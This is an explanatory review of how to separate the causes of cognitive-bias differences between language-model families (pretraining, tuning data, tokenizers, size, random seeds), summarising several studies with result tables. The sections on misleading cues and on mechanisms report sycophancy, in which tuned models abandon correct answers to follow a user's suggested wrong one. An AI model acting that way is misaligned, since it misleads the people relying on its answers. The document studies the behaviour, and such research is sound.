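The causes of differences between families are easy to mix up. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) describes its comparison of Claude-3.5-Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama models as a controlled test of four post-training methods, but the models also come from four developers with different data and architectures, any of which could explain a difference. The study's comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-70B is much better controlled because the two share a tokenizer and training corpus. Causes are also hard to separate in regressions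 on training features, like those in CogBench, when the features occur together.

Researchers can avoid most hidden instructions by using the developer's API. The other causes are built into the model and need special comparisons.

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes from one release | Number of parameters | Training method, if the small model learned from the large one |
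| A base model and its tuned version | Post-training | How well the prompt format suits each |
| Checkpoints saved during one training run | Amount or stage of training | The mix of data, if it changes between stages |
| Repeated training with new random seeds | Chance | Nothing |
| Two base models tuned on the same data | Pretraining | Architecture, tokenizer and size |
| Copies of one model with different tokenizers | Tokenizer | How much text a given number of tokens covers |

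Model families may differ partly because they use different tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training data, but with different tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer affected performance in every language, most of all in those with little training data. Neither paper tested psychological effects, but a family difference that appears only in Zulu, for example, could easily come from the tokenizer.

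### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by swapping the tuning data of two models, which they call cross-tuning. They used OLMo-7B, whose tuning data (Tulu-2) consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5-11B, whose tuning data (Flan) consists of more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. They tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 models. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that tuning adds.

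The researchers chose OLMo and T5 because the versions tuned by their developers showed some biases in opposite directions. For example, the certainty effect (a preference for a sure outcome over a better gamble) was −0.13 in tuned OLMo and 0.17 in tuned T5, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive scores mean the expected human bias.

The study measured each of 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. In an anchoring test, for example, the model plays a manager who decides what share of the testing equipment to use for a new protocol. In the biasing version, the model is first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each.

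Each model then had a list of 32 scores. The team used the silhouette score to test whether these lists were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data. This score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. When the lists held separate scores for 6,000 scenarios, both groupings were significantly better than chance, but grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034). The pattern was the same in six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that others had tuned on shared datasets.

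Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. The evidence supports ranking pretraining first, but a silhouette score of 0.104 means that the groups of models overlap heavily. The paper also lists every model's scores, and a breakdown of their variance shows how large the effect is.

| Source of variation among the 12 models | Share of the variance in bias scores |
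|---|---|
| Base model | 20% |
| Instruction data | 13% |
| Particular combination of base model and data | 11% |
| Random seed | 56% |

Noise between seeds inflates the first three shares. After subtracting it, the base model accounts for about twice as much variance as the instruction data. But more than half of the variation is between models that differ only in their seed. With OLMo and Tulu-2, for instance, the status-quo bias scores for the three seeds were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

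Individual biases also differed in their causes. The framing effect depended on the base model. It averaged 0.52 and 0.47 in OLMo with the two datasets, and 0.13 and 0.11 in T5. Loss aversion seemed to depend on the data, averaging 0.19 and 0.17 after training on Tulu-2 but −0.09 and −0.02 after training on Flan. One such pattern among 32 biases could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that all biases have the same origin.

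The experiment's main limitation is that it used only two base models, both small by current standards. They differ in architecture as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here covers several possible causes. To save computing time, the team used LoRA, which trains a limited number of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices may have weakened the influence of the instruction data. Scores averaged over seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). The experiment also stopped at instruction tuning, so it provides no evidence about training from human feedback.

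### Post-training and misleading cues

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about another kind of bias. They gave base and tuned models from five families multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark that C is the answer, an irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier reply in which the model chose a wrong answer. The table counts the questions on which a model was right without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

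| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to switch, so these counts may exaggerate the contrast. For OLMo 2, the paper also gives rates that avoid this problem. Among questions the model had answered correctly without the cue, it switched on 5.3% before instruction tuning and 57.7% after it. Base and tuned models received the same prompts, but these were worded as instructions, which base models may handle badly.

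Qwen is a real exception, possibly because of its pretraining data. Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. The base model may therefore have picked up an assistant's habits before post-training began, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If this explains the exception, model families differ in how much assistant behavior they learn in pretraining rather than post-training.

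### Do the two results conflict?

Gupta and colleagues measured how much tuning changes a model, while Itzhak and colleagues measured what makes tuned models differ from one another, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an effect is 0 points in one base model and 2 in another, and tuning adds 20 points to both. Tuning then causes nearly all of the effect in each tuned model, but pretraining causes the whole difference between them. Itzhak and colleagues' base models scored close to zero on the biases for which the study reports scores before and after tuning, so most of the visible bias in that study also appeared during tuning.

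The behaviours also differ. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, looked at how firmly models hold arbitrary preferences. They asked a model 30 times to choose, for example, a random popular butterfly, and then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. If DR is the share of direct answers that go to the favourite, and FR is the share of situations in which that favourite returns, the depth of the bias is

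π = DR × FR

A bias counts as deep if DR is above 0.65 and π is above 0.40, and as shallow if only DR is above its threshold. After instruction tuning, OLMo 3 7B chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of situations, which is a deep bias. Its preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, appearing in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of situations.

The researchers followed 4,442 such choices through the released stages of OLMo 3 7B.

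| Stage | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| End of post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Shallow biases increased almost fivefold, while the share of deep biases hardly changed. Some of the deep biases still did not carry over from pretraining. Even among the deepest (π above 0.8), the tuned model had the same favourite as the base model in only 62.3% of cases, compared with 20.7% among the shallowest.

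Vo and colleagues also found that further training on varied answers reduced both deep and shallow biases by about 41% of their starting levels. They report that deep biases are harder to remove because those fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were fewer deep biases to begin with. Pretraining may therefore set a preference without making it especially resistant to later training.

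These results suggest that, roughly, pretraining sets many of the preferences that survive a change of wording, while post-training has more influence on how a model reacts to the particular prompt, including misleading cues. In the One-Word Census, instruction tuning was the largest single step towards the answers that most models share. This is consistent with that division because the census used only direct questions, so it would count preferences whether or not they survive rewording.

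Training stages after instruction tuning don't always have much effect. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 1B favours the more stereotyped of two sentences, where 50% means no preference. The rate was 59.1% after instruction tuning and 59.4% near the end of post-training. The study covers only one small model, and it tests preferences between sentences rather than what the model tells a user.

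The best test of post-training would apply several methods to the same base model, so that pretraining could not explain differences between the resulting versions. OLMo 3 7B makes this possible because its developers released three versions that start from the same weights: one tuned for reasoning, one tuned for conversation, and one trained by reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses all three, along with stage-by-stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus.

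### Size within a family

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested whether a model's size affects a moral judgement. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as by detaining suspects without charge, and translated them into seven other languages. Models wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 scored the paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

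Endorsement showed no systematic relation to model size within any of the three families compared: Qwen 3 (8 to 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), and Mistral (12 to 123 billion).

A comparison across families could easily have suggested otherwise. The same study has a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, with these average scores:

| Model | Parameters | Endorsement |
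|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 2.84 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 3.47 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 3.27 |

A researcher with only these four models would probably report that larger models are more willing to limit human rights. But each model comes from a different developer, so the apparent trend could just as well reflect Google's post-training or Alibaba's data.

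With three or four sizes per family, only a fairly strong and regular trend with size would stand out, so the absence of one is limited evidence that size doesn't matter. Samway and colleagues give no interval for how large a trend they could have missed. Size is also ambiguous for Qwen 3 235B, which uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token. Samway and colleagues suggest that the patterns reflect training data or post-training, but the lack of a clear size effect does not show which of these is responsible.

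*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more exact method. It tests whether changing a model's internal state can alter the output more strongly in larger models. Tanyel and Ayvaz took three sizes each of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama and, for each of 84 tasks per family, calculated the ratio of a larger model's result to a smaller one's. Comparing results on the same task removes differences in difficulty. They then took the median ratio and resampled the tasks to get an interval. They counted the effect as growing only if the interval ruled out zero change both from the smallest model to the middle one and from the smallest to the largest.

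The maximum effect passed this test in all three families. From the smallest model to the largest, it grew by 24% in Pythia, 30% in Qwen2.5 and 41% in Llama.

Even this design does not isolate size completely. Meta made the two smaller Llama models by cutting down the largest and training them on its output. The smaller Qwen2.5 and Llama models use the same weights for input and output tokens, while the largest ones use separate weights. Pythia has neither problem and shows the same growth, so these differences probably don't explain all of it. Agreement across families is valuable because each family has different complications.

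Psychologists could use the same method with prompts in place of tasks. Differences would usually be safer than ratios, which are unreliable when an effect is close to zero or changes sign. Samway and colleagues gave the same scenarios to models of every size, so psychologists could analyze their data this way and estimate an interval for the trend with size that they did not find.

An apparent effect of model size can also come from the amount of training. In the false-belief study, larger models tended to be more accurate, but they may also have had better or longer training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 2 and similarly sized Pythia models on the same task over the course of pretraining. Accuracy depended on both model size and the number of tokens seen. The Pythia models had seen roughly a tenth as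 many tokens as the OLMo 2 models, so a gap between the two families at equal size would not be surprising.

### How much is chance?

Two models with the same data and architecture can still differ because training starts from random weights. In the Pythia models that Trott compared, attention heads that focus on the preceding token appeared at very consistent points in training, but where in the network they appeared was less consistent.

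The larger models developed these heads a little earlier, faster and more strongly. The growth curves of different seeds correlated almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate highly. In the smallest models, the heads formed in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others.

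Chance in tuning can affect behaviour much more visibly. In the cross-tuning study, the typical standard deviation between seeds was about 0.14 (the root mean square over all biases), so the difference between two models that differ only in seed would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The developers' tuned versions of OLMo and T5 differed by 0.30 on the certainty effect, only about one and a half times that standard deviation.

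Researchers who compare one Llama model with one Qwen model cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the random seeds used in training. Commercial developers rarely release versions of the same model trained with different seeds, so the practical substitute is to test several releases from each family. These releases differ in more than their seeds, but an effect that appears in all of them is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

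### From mechanism to behaviour

Looking inside a model can help explain why model families differ, but finding a mechanism does not establish that the model shows the behaviour. Trott identified attention heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. A change of layer may make no difference to behaviour.

A model can also have a mechanism and hardly use it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ranked attention heads by their effect on agreement with a user, in a base model and its tuned version. The two models shared seven of their ten most important early heads and nine of their ten most important late heads. Tuning barely changed the effects of the late heads but more than doubled those of the strongest early heads. A researcher who only checked whether the heads existed would miss most of what tuning had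 changed.

Similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. For each bias, Gupta and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates cases where the model follows a cue from cases where it resists. Following a user's suggestion and sticking to a fake earlier answer look similar in a model's behaviour, but they had different directions in every family. Four of the biases had closely related directions in Qwen, but in Llama the directions for those four were no more alike than any others.

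Changing a model's activations and observing the result gives stronger evidence than a correlation does. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the direction for a bias, the tuned models gave the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had misled them, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore influences the behaviour, but subtracting it leaves most of the errors. The experiment covers only immediate one-letter answers. In a pilot where the models reasoned first, the direction for the bias was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the original one.

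An intervention can produce an effect that the model would not produce by itself. A common method copies part of a model's internal state from one input to another, using training to choose the part that changes the output most. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with copying the whole state. Just before the output, copying the learned part typically changed the answer 1.6 to 3 times as much as copying the whole state, depending on the model. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the procedure to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising the change in output. If a learned intervention works better in Llama than in Qwen, researchers should therefore copy the whole state in both models before concluding that the families differ.
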